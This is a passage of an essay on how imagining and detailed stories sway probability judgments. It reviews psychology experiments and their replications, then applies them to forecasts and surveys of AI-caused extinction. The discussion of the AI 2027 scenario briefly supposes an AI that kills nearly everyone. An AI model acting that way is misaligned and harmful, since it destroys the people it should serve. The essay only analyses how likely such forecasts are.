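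Another of Hirt and Markman's experiments tested whether explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely because of the facts people remember. They gave 548 students detailed information about two fictional high school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Students who explained a big Medway win remembered more facts in Medway's favour and rated Medway's chances higher than students who explained nothing. Other students explained both a narrow Medway win and a big one. They also remembered mostly facts that favoured Medway, but their predictions were no more favourable to Medway than those of students who explained nothing.

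This result is surprising because one might expect two explanations of a Medway win to be more persuasive than one. It counts against the idea that people recall facts and predict whatever outcome those facts favour. Hirt and Markman concluded that explaining a second result, even a similar one, showed students that the game was hard to predict and led them to consider other ways it could go. They still thought that people judge an outcome by how easily they can construct it, rather than by which facts they remember. Koehler's view is similar, except that he thought the bias begins when people treat one outcome as true.

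In the remaining experiment, Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, balanced so that it showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. The students then estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success. Those who explained nothing put it at 0.32 on average, those who explained why risk-takers would do well put it at 0.65, and those who explained why risk-takers would do badly put it at −0.17. Students who explained two different relationships gave averages between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they had explained. They were not simply averaging the two relationships, because then their estimates would have depended on the pair. Nor did they seem confused, because they were as confident as everyone else.

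A disaster film resembles the task of explaining only a Montreal victory, because it follows one outcome to the end and gives the audience no reason to consider another. If the same process is at work, viewers could correct for it by working out a different plausible ending, such as engineers noticing a fault early and shutting the system down. The remedy should work just as well for people who have only pictured AI going well. But Hirt and Markman did not test it on a film audience, and their participants made their predictions within minutes of writing their explanations.

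### Does the feeling of ease matter?

An event that is easy to imagine usually brings a lot to mind. People might judge it likely because imagining it feels easy, or because they have thought of so much evidence for it. To separate these explanations, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues ran an experiment in 1991 in which they asked people to write down either six or twelve times they had been assertive, and then to rate how assertive they were. People who wrote twelve examples had more evidence that they were assertive, but had found the task harder.

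Those who wrote twelve examples rated themselves as less assertive. Schwarz and colleagues took this to mean that people had noticed how hard it was to find examples and concluded that they couldn't be very assertive. Hundreds of studies then used the same method for other judgments, including how vulnerable people feel to illness.

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 of these studies in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*. In studies that tried to reproduce the basic effect on a closely related judgment, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and the judgment was 0.25, a medium-sized effect. The effect shrank or reversed when people had another explanation for the difficulty, such as distracting music, which is what we would expect if people were treating difficulty as information.

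In studies that measured the feeling of ease, it accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. Weingarten and Hutchinson mention other explanations that researchers have proposed. For instance, someone struggling to find a twelfth example of assertiveness may start to remember times when they gave in, which changes what they recall as well as how easily they recall it.

They also found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. If journals mostly print significant results, small studies are published mostly when their effects happen to be large. Analysts can correct for this by plotting each effect's size against the study's precision and estimating what a perfectly precise study would find. This and similar corrections reduced the correlation from 0.25 to between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the method.

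In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, published on Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that even the corrected figures are far too high. He found that these figures depended heavily on seven results from samples of fewer than ten people. Six of the seven came from a single dissertation on 198 children, which reported its results separately by age and topic. When he gave larger studies more weight, the estimate fell to 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.052).

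Schimmack then assembled 128 published studies, including newer ones, and again got an estimate close to zero after correction. Of these studies, 83% reported a significant result, but he estimated from the pattern of results that only about 8% would have done so if researchers had published every test they ran. He also pointed out that the original evidence was weak. In the third of the 1991 experiments, the comparisons between listing few and many examples involved about 20 people each, and neither was significant on its own.

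Corrections for unpublished results are shaky, since much the same data can yield an estimate of 0.19 or roughly zero depending on how an analyst weights them. Large new experiments are more informative. In 2019, David Yeager and colleagues published one that repeated the assertiveness study with 1,325 people and found no significant effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer reported four studies in 2021, including a replication of the original with 661 people. In three of the four, people who had to find more examples found the task harder, but there was no evidence that this changed their ratings of their assertiveness or their confidence.

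The feeling of ease may still matter for some judgments. Most people have a stable idea of how assertive they are, which, Schimmack notes, makes that judgment hard to influence. He identified 36 studies with stronger evidence, including some about things on which people have less settled opinions, such as how expensive a shop is. But five of the 36 came from Lawrence Sanna, who later retracted eight articles amid suspicions of fraud, and Schimmack wants preregistered replications before trusting the rest.

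These failures are a reason for caution about the imagining experiments, but they do not refute them, because those experiments changed what people had in mind as well as how easy it felt. Carroll's samples were not large, and he worked at a time when psychologists rarely published null results. The weak claim has better support than any one of those studies could give it, because different laboratories found evidence for it over several decades, with elections, sports results and illnesses.

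Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people overrate how often letters such as K begin a word has held up much better. *Many Labs 3*, a project that repeated well-known experiments at many universities, replicated it in 2016. The average preference for the first position was half a standard deviation from neutral (d = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.54).

The letter task doesn't separate ease from content, however. People find it easier to think of words that start with K, so they also think of more of them. The replication confirms that what comes to mind can distort estimates of frequency. The assertiveness studies were meant to show a more surprising effect, that a feeling of difficulty can outweigh the examples themselves, and this effect failed to replicate.

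### Vivid descriptions

In the imagining experiments, people constructed the event themselves, whereas films and news reports supply much of the imagery. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, a 1982 review by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, found surprisingly little support for the idea that more vivid information has more influence on people's judgments. Vivid information often had no more influence than the same information in plainer form. More than thirty years later, Blondé and Girandola still used the word "elusive" in the title of their review of vividness and persuasion.

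One possible reason is that a vivid message does not necessarily make people imagine anything. In a review of consumer research, MacInnis and Price describe mental imagery as a way of processing information in which people combine impressions from several senses into a whole, rather than working with words and numbers. Readers can take in a colourful description as words without forming a picture. They may also remember the vivid details but miss the main point. For example, a report on a software failure that dwells on the smoke in the server room might leave readers with a strong memory of the smoke but no better understanding of how such failures happen.

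Persuasion is also different from judging probability. A vivid account of a plane crash might convince people that airlines should spend more on safety without changing how often they think planes crash. A film can likewise be gripping and memorable without changing what its viewers expect to happen in the future.

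## Experiments with detailed stories

Adding an event to a story can make it more convincing, but it can never make it more probable, because the added event also has to happen. "The company will fail" covers every way a company can fail. "The company's biggest customer will go bankrupt and the company will fail" covers only some of them, yet many people would find it easier to believe because it gives a reason for the failure.

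### The conjunction rule

Under the *conjunction rule*, two things happening together cannot be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, because every case in which both happen is a case in which A happens. People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge the combination more probable than one of its parts.

The probability of a longer story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If a story has six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story is about 26% likely (0.8⁶). A reader who finds each step likely may conclude that the story is likely too, although at least one step would fail about three times in four. Adding a seventh step at 80% would reduce the probability to 21%. For the six-step story to be 80%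 likely, each step would have to be about 96% likely.

### Floods, invasions and motives

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people's forecasts follow the rule that an event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the probability of a flood in the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Half were asked about a massive flood somewhere in North America, and the other half about a flood caused by an earthquake in California. The second event is one way for the first to happen, but the students who read about the earthquake gave higher estimates.

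That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high estimates.

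| Outcome | Added event | Outcome alone | Outcome with added event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Mentioning the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that mentioning the oil price made less difference because anyone asked about a large fall in consumption already thinks of rising prices. If so, a detail raises estimates most when it supplies a cause that readers would not have thought of themselves.

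A crime story gave a similar result. Students read about Mr. P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction, and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, even though the shorter statement also covers killing an employee for any other reason.

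These results fit the weak claim, since participants gave a higher probability to a story that was easier to construct. They do not support the strong claim, because the forecasters who read about the invasion had a coherent story of a superpower crisis and still put its probability at only about 1 in 200.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the average for the detailed version was too high or the average for the plain one too low, though they cannot both be right. No single forecaster broke the conjunction rule, because each saw only one version. Those who read only about a diplomatic break may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of an invasion of Poland. In that case, the detailed version reminded its readers of a possibility they would otherwise have missed.

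### Does the wording cause the error?

Some critics think people commit the conjunction fallacy because they read the question differently from the experimenter. Asked to compare "Mr. F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", a reader might take the first to mean that he is 55 or younger. This kind of misreading cannot explain the diplomatic forecasts because, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so nothing suggested to the group asked only about a break in relations to leave out breaks caused by an invasion.

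Another possibility is that people instead answer a question about cause and effect, such as how common heart attacks are among men over 55. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 55 students that question, the average answer was 59%. The original question asked what percentage of all men were over 55 and had had a heart attack, and students who committed the fallacy on it gave an average of 45%. So they had not just swapped one question for the other, though the link between age and heart attacks probably raised their answers. When the researchers removed that link by pairing one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man, the share of students choosing the combination fell from 58% to 29%.

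Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages made the error much less common. When students estimated what percentage of surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the higher figure for the combination. When they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. This fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. People evidently understand the rule well enough to apply it when they think of a group they could count.

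But those students answered both questions side by side, while a newspaper reader who comes across a detailed scenario sees no plainer version of it. Researchers long disputed whether counting helps in that situation, mostly by arguing about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people in the early studies judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

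Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, thought the word "and" partly caused the error. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are either, so "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in both groups. He gave the problem to students in Munich. Those who got that phrase estimated that it fitted 337 of 1,000 women like Linda, and 30% of them asked which meaning he intended. Other students estimated that 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" and 132 were bank tellers, so the error disappeared with clearer wording.

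Kahneman disagreed with Hertwig, and they agreed to run joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as referee. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) report the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and each saw only one of the descriptions being compared. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is awkward but hard to misread, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. The experiments also varied how many other categories, such as high school teachers, participants had to judge at the same time.

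Twenty years later Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the comparison with 1,032 people online, having registered their plans in advance. The average estimates per 100 people like Linda were:

| Experiment | Other categories judged | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
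|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, second | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, third | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments but failed in the second, which he admitted surprised him completely. He suggested that people read a phrase more carefully when they judge it on its own, but judge by resemblance when they compare it with other categories. Hertwig replied that the extra categories in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for "and are" about the same. An experimenter could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the categories.

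The 2021 result is hard to reconcile with either explanation of the second experiment. People again judged one phrase alone, and the clearer wording made no difference. The result supports Kahneman's original view that ambiguity is not the main cause of the error, and that asking for numbers of people does not remove it when each person sees only one description.

Linda may be an unusually favourable case, however. The same participants read about James, a rebellious son of artists who dropped out of college, and estimated how many people like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. In 2021 they gave slightly lower estimates for the combination than for Republicans alone (about 15 against 18 in 100). Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that James's description suggested an artist less strongly than Linda's suggested a feminist. Participants thought 36 in 100 people like him were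 artists, while 58 in 100 like her were feminists. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in the atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

An extra detail therefore makes a description seem more probable only if it fits what people already believe about the case. Answers to the Linda and James problems depend on how well a person matches a type, while judgments about a forecast depend on how well one event explains another, so the replication supports the results on floods and invasions only indirectly.

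### Pricing a specific danger

People can make the same kind of error with money. In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people to make hypothetical insurance purchases. One was a $100,000 life insurance policy for a flight to London. Johnson (2004) reports in *Rediscovering Risk* that people would pay an average of $14.12 for a policy covering death from terrorism and $12.13 for one covering death from any cause. The second policy covers terrorism too, along with other causes such as engine failure or a heart attack.

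Johnson's explanation is that terrorism comes to mind more easily than "any cause". In the same research, people would pay $89.10 for insurance against a hospital stay caused by disease but only $41.53 for insurance against a stay for any reason.

However, these prices don't directly measure how likely people thought an attack was. If people had priced the terrorism policy purely by its expected payout, $14.12 would imply that they expected about 1 passenger in 7,000 to die in an attack, and few would have agreed with that if asked. Some may have offered more because they especially dreaded dying this way. Dread cannot justify offering less for the broader policy, which covers the same attack, but it may partly explain why the word "terrorism" raised the price. The prices were also hypothetical, and nobody had to pay them.

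### What scenarios did to experts' probabilities

Planners often use scenarios to open people's minds. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, tested how scenarios affect the probabilities experts assign and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts judged how likely various outcomes were for Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and for Japan. They then worked through detailed scenarios leading to those outcomes.

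The exercise made too many outcomes seem likely. Experts raised their estimates for one possibility after another, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. Tetlock found this more often among foxes, his term for open-minded experts who drew on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explained most things by one big idea. Foxes could usually see how a scenario might happen, including scenarios that a hedgehog could dismiss for clashing with the big idea.

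This seems to conflict with the baseball study, in which explaining a second team's victory made fans less confident in the first, but the tasks were different. Fans reconsidered one outcome after thinking about a rival, whereas Tetlock's experts followed many branching stories and had to estimate a probability for each. Considering alternatives may keep people from overestimating one story's probability only if they remember that the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 100%.

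The experts could have caught their mistake by adding up their estimates, but a reader who has seen only one scenario can't make that check. The Brookings report on futurists warned in 2020 that government agencies create the same problem when they commission work on a particular scenario, because everyone involved then tends to overrate its likelihood. It cites a finding that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios the RAND Corporation produced in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

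### AI 2027

The best-known detailed story about advanced AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. Early in 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models. By March, OpenBrain has AI that codes better than any human. The company uses it to speed up research, and by the end of the year has systems far more capable than people at everything. The story then branches into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of the technology.

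Kokotajlo and his colleagues compared their task to the American military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan, and did not present the format as proof that this will happen. They argued that writing down the whole sequence makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. Concrete predictions also let readers check later who was right, which is impossible with a vague warning that AI could be dangerous. They have since stressed that when they published, 2027 was the single year they considered most likely for such AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Even the most likely of a thousand possible stories may have only a 1 in 100 chance of happening.

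The Brookings report predicted that AI scenarios would seem more likely the more events they contained. In May 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, applied the conjunction rule to *AI 2027*. He argued that the story depends on many separate things going a particular way, and that multiplying their probabilities gives a very low probability for the whole.

That is right about the exact story, but the size of the discount depends on how the steps are related. If AI learns to code better than any human, faster AI research becomes more likely too, so multiplying the two chances as though they were unrelated gives too low a figure. A catastrophe could also happen without many of the story's details, such as a company called OpenBrain, a theft by China or a breakthrough in March.

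The forecasts for 2025 were somewhat early. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected AI agents to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best scores that August were about 75%. When they graded the year's predictions in February 2026, they estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. This was their own assessment, though anyone can check the benchmark scores.

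As of December 2026, the forecasts that matter most, from the superhuman coder of March 2027 onwards, are still in the future. If the early steps come true, the whole story becomes more probable, but the later steps are still not established. In the six-step example, the chance of the whole story rises from 26% to 41% once two steps have happened. A missed date makes the exact timetable wrong but may do little harm to the broader forecast.

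Defenders of detailed scenarios can accept all of this arithmetic, because one specific path can show that a broad outcome is reachable even if that path is unlikely. A tourist who doubts that anyone can get from Paris to Rome by train needs to see only one workable timetable, even if few travellers will take those trains. Tversky and Kahneman themselves wrote that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

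Exercises can also teach lessons that do not depend on the exact story. In 2001 American officials played out a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. Brookings says it revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Those weaknesses would matter in many epidemics, however unlikely that attack was.

A story shows that an outcome is reachable, though, only if each step is possible in the real world. Brookings recommends that scenarios change as little as they can about the present, and in 2020 it gave the assumption that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, as an example of what to avoid. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development, so it would probably have failed that test. The test is risky, because a planner who applies it strictly will also reject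 accurate forecasts of sudden change. Whether AI can accelerate its own development has to be judged from evidence about AI research, not from the quality of the story or a rule against bold stories.

The conjunction rule can also set a minimum probability for a scenario's outcome. Suppose the six steps in the example end in a disaster. The story has a 26% chance, and the disaster is at least that likely because other stories could also end in it. But small changes to the estimates for the steps can change this minimum a lot. If each step is 60% likely instead of 80%, the minimum falls to about 5%.

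## Do equally imaginable events get equal probabilities?

No published experiment appears to have tested the strong claim directly. Szpunar and Schacter came closest, using encounters that were equally easy to imagine but not equally plausible. But they invented the encounters, so there were no real probabilities to compare with the ratings.

The other evidence is indirect. Psychologists have found several reasons why people give similar probabilities to very different events, and none of them requires the events to be equally easy to imagine. If a survey found similar ratings for a machine takeover and an ordinary hazard, any of these reasons could explain it.

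### What a proper test would need

An experimenter would need events with known and very different probabilities, such as poker hands. The chance of being dealt a full house in five cards is 1 in 694, and the chance of a royal flush is 1 in 649,740. People who don't play poker could look at a picture of each hand, rate how easily they can imagine being dealt it, and estimate its probability. The strong claim predicts that people who find the two hands equally easy to imagine will give them the same probability, even though a full house is over 900 times as likely.

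Some hands are easier to imagine for one person than for another, so the experimenter should compare hands that the same person rated equally easy. The ratings and the estimates should be a few weeks apart, because imagining a hand might make it seem more likely. The answer scale should allow very small numbers. To count as equal, the two estimates would have to fall within a margin set in advance, such as a factor of two. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough, since a small study can easily miss one.

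Even identical estimates would not be enough to confirm the strong claim, because a novice might guess 1 in 1,000 for both hands simply from having no idea how rare either is. The claim also requires estimates to differ when one hand is easier to imagine. To test that, the experimenter would have to make one hand easier to imagine, perhaps by having people picture it repeatedly, and check that its estimate then moved away from the other.

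A simpler method would be to have people rate dozens of events for ease of imagining and for probability, and correlate the ratings. A high correlation would be weak evidence for the strong claim, because common events are usually easier to imagine. If ease and judged probability each correlated at 0.7 with real frequency and were otherwise unrelated, they would still correlate with each other at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). It would be more useful to test whether real frequency still predicts people's probability judgments among events that are equally easy to imagine. Under the strong claim, it should not. Nobody seems to have published that analysis either.

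### Equal shares for everything on the list

People who know nothing about a set of possibilities often treat them all as equally likely. That is reasonable for the faces of a die, but in most cases the probabilities they assign depend on how they divide up the possibilities.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). When asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities, and an equal split gives 1/2. When asked whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven, which gives 1/7. Both questions are about the same event, but people's estimates leaned towards the equal split the wording suggested.

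Those studies were small, with between 42 and 144 people in each of the four that Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated with 603 Americans. Half of the Americans saw wording that suggested two possibilities, and half saw wording that suggested the full list. The median estimates were:

| Event | Equal split of the full list | Median, two-way wording | Median, full-list wording |
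|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| IBM's share price rises most out of 30 companies | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of ten jobs for 100 applicants | 10% | 70% | 50% |

Mentioning the full list raised people's estimates on the weekday question, because five of the seven days are weekdays. If it had only made people more cautious, their estimates should have fallen here too.

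Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, and the difference for IBM could have been due to chance on the main statistical test. An experiment on choices did not replicate. In 2003, 23% of people given the two-way wording turned down a sure $10 for a chance of $50 if a particular share rose most, compared with 11% of people given the full-list wording. In the new study, the figures were 21% and 24%. The original researchers paid some participants according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman did not, which may have affected the result. Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* lists it as mixed. Wording evidently changes the probabilities people state, but it's less clear whether it changes their choices.

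A hot Sunday is presumably as easy to picture under one wording as under the other, yet people gave it different probabilities, so something besides ease of imagining affected their answers. And when people do spread their estimates evenly across a list, it may be because they have no reason to prefer one item to another, not because the items are equally easy to imagine. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, and their answers still depended on how the wording divided up the possibilities.

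Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people overlooked the gaps in the car fault tree partly because they didn't think of the missing causes, and partly because they started by giving each branch an equal share, which is larger when there are fewer branches. They found that this tendency was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

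A survey on AI could produce the same effect. Suppose it asks people to divide 100% among five possible causes of human extinction: nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change, an asteroid and AI. Someone with no opinion might give each 20%. If the survey instead lists AI accidents and AI misuse separately, the same person might give each of the six items about 17%, for an AI total of 33%. The survey's layout would explain the increase, even if AI disasters had become no easier to picture.

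### Support for a description and for its rivals

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, which explains how such judgments depend on wording. They held that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and people judge its probability by comparing its support with that of the alternative:

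P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for descriptions A and B. Suppose "the project will finish late" has a support of 2 and "the project will finish on time" has a support of 3. The judged probability of finishing late is then 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%.

Now suppose the first description becomes "the project will finish late because of illness, a supplier, bad weather or some other reason". This covers the same outcomes, but it reminds people of causes they might have overlooked. If its support rises to 3, the judged probability rises to 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Tversky and Koehler called listing the causes in this way *unpacking*. They also expected the total to be even higher if people judged each cause separately.

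In one study, students estimated on average that a randomly chosen death had a 58% chance of being due to natural causes. Other students gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. The same tendency to give higher estimates when specific causes are named may help explain the high prices people offered for terrorism insurance.

Support can come from ease of imagining, and unpacking probably works partly by bringing things to mind. But support can also come from resemblance, remembered statistics or a good argument, so two descriptions can have equal support without being equally easy to imagine.

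Support theory also conflicts with the strong claim, under which the alternatives to an event should not affect its judged probability. In support theory, they always do. Suppose two events are equally easy to picture and each has a support of 1. If one has an alternative with a support of 1 and the other has an alternative with a support of 9, their judged probabilities are 50% and 10%. Hirt and Markman's baseball fans behaved much like this when they considered a strong rival to Montreal.

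Unpacking can also lower estimates when the examples are unusual. In a 2004 study by Steven Sloman and colleagues, people who read a description of death from disease that named a few uncommon diseases, followed by "or any other disease", gave it a lower probability than people who read only about disease. The uncommon diseases may have drawn attention away from cancer and heart disease. Similarly, a survey that describes the danger of AI through strange examples might get lower estimates than one that just asks about AI.

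### When 50% means "I don't know"

Surveys that ask for probabilities often get far more answers of exactly 50% than of 40% or 60%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who write "50" have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and mean only that they have no idea. Someone who answers 50% about both a machine takeover and a burst pipe may therefore not know how likely either is, rather than think them equally likely.

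A minority of people who answer 50% because they don't know can make the averages for two hazards look almost the same. Suppose 100 people judge two hazards, and 30 of them answer 50% for both for this reason. The other 70 give one hazard 1% and the other 0.01%. The averages are 15.7% and 15.0%, although everyone with an opinion thinks one hazard is a hundred times as likely as the other. The medians, which depend only on the middle answers, are 1% and 0.01%.

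It is hard to tell how many fifties are of this kind, because a yes-or-no question also suggests an equal split between two possibilities. Ding and Feldman's data give a rough idea. On the question about Sunday's temperature, 19% of people with the two-way wording answered within five percentage points of 50%, as did 11% of people with the full-list wording, who had little reason to choose such a number. Some of that 11% may have been saying they didn't know.

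### A percentage or "1 in X"

How a survey asks for a number can change the answers far more than any of these effects. The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on the threats and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates from the general public, recruited online.

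When the institute asked the public for percentages, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that these results might make one wonder whether consulting the specialists had been worthwhile.

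The researchers went back to the same sample with a different question. They first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Who answered, and how | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
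|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530. A government that weighed costs against benefits would spend enormous sums to remove the larger risk and hardly anything to remove the smaller one.

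Nobody measured how easily these people could imagine human extinction, but imagining it can hardly have become hundreds of thousands of times harder between the two surveys. So something besides ease of imagining must have affected their answers.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes barely changed. It was 40% when people gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds. These are ratios of medians, so they don't describe any one person's answers. People seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how the danger from AI compared with the danger overall, but not of how large either was.

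### Which number do people believe?

The smaller figure may not be the public's real opinion, even though people had some help in reaching it, because the examples changed along with the format. The examples may have caused *anchoring*, in which people's estimates stay close to a number they have recently seen, even if it has little to do with the question. Someone who has just read about a 1 in 10 million chance may give a similar estimate. The usual percentage scale can act as an anchor too, because it draws attention to the whole numbers from 1 to 99.

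Karger has described a later version of the survey that left out the rarest examples. Several people picked the lowest number they could see. He was not sure whether they had badly misjudged the risk or were only trying to say that it was very low. If they meant "as low as it goes", they would give the same answer for any two events that seemed extremely unlikely, even if one was a thousand times as likely as the other.

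Whole percentages have a similar effect. In a 2018 online survey, 395 Americans typed in their estimate of the percentage chance that humanity would die out within 50 years. About a third entered 0 and 19% entered 1, but only 5% entered anything in between. Some surveys don't let people give small probabilities. In a survey of 2,073 people that Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley published in 2015, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labeled "No chance, almost no chance". Someone who thought extinction had a 1 in 200 chance would presumably have ticked the same box as someone who thought it had a 1 in a billion chance.

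People may also use a percentage loosely, as they would a word like "unlikely". Karger gave the example of a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. By his account, she said she had to be an optimist and put the chance at about 15%. She may have meant only that it was unlikely but worth taking seriously. If so, it would be a mistake to compare her 15% with a 15% chance of rain.

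The institute's result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the change to "1 in X". To find out, researchers would need four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without examples. They should also vary the examples, since a list of common events might raise estimates as much as a list of rare ones lowered them. No published follow-up appears to have done this for extinction from AI. Medians for such questions can also differ between samples when the wording stays the same. In online surveys in 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people each the same question about extinction within 50 years, and their medians differed by a factor of at least 10,000.

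### Experts and very small probabilities

The institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. These groups are probably less easily swayed than the public, because most had thought about the risks or about probability before. But even a much smaller drop than the public's would matter. If odds and examples lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of only 1,000, it would go from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

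Both groups in the tournament could use small percentages. For extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, the experts' median was 0.004%, and the superforecasters' was almost identical. The experts therefore put the risk of extinction from AI at about 750 times the natural risk, and the superforecasters put it at about 95 times. Asteroid impacts are common in disaster films, so the forecasters may have found them as easy to picture as an AI catastrophe, though nobody checked. If they did, these estimates count against the strong claim, at least among people who know something about the subject.

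Both groups could consult a geological record of asteroid impacts, which probably helped them agree. They had nothing comparable for AI, and four months of discussion did little to reduce their disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges limits to how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate unprecedented events.

Psychologists have known for decades that people handle tiny probabilities badly. Morris (2023) notes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but tend to give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A survey on AI takeover may therefore increase the worry it is supposed to measure.

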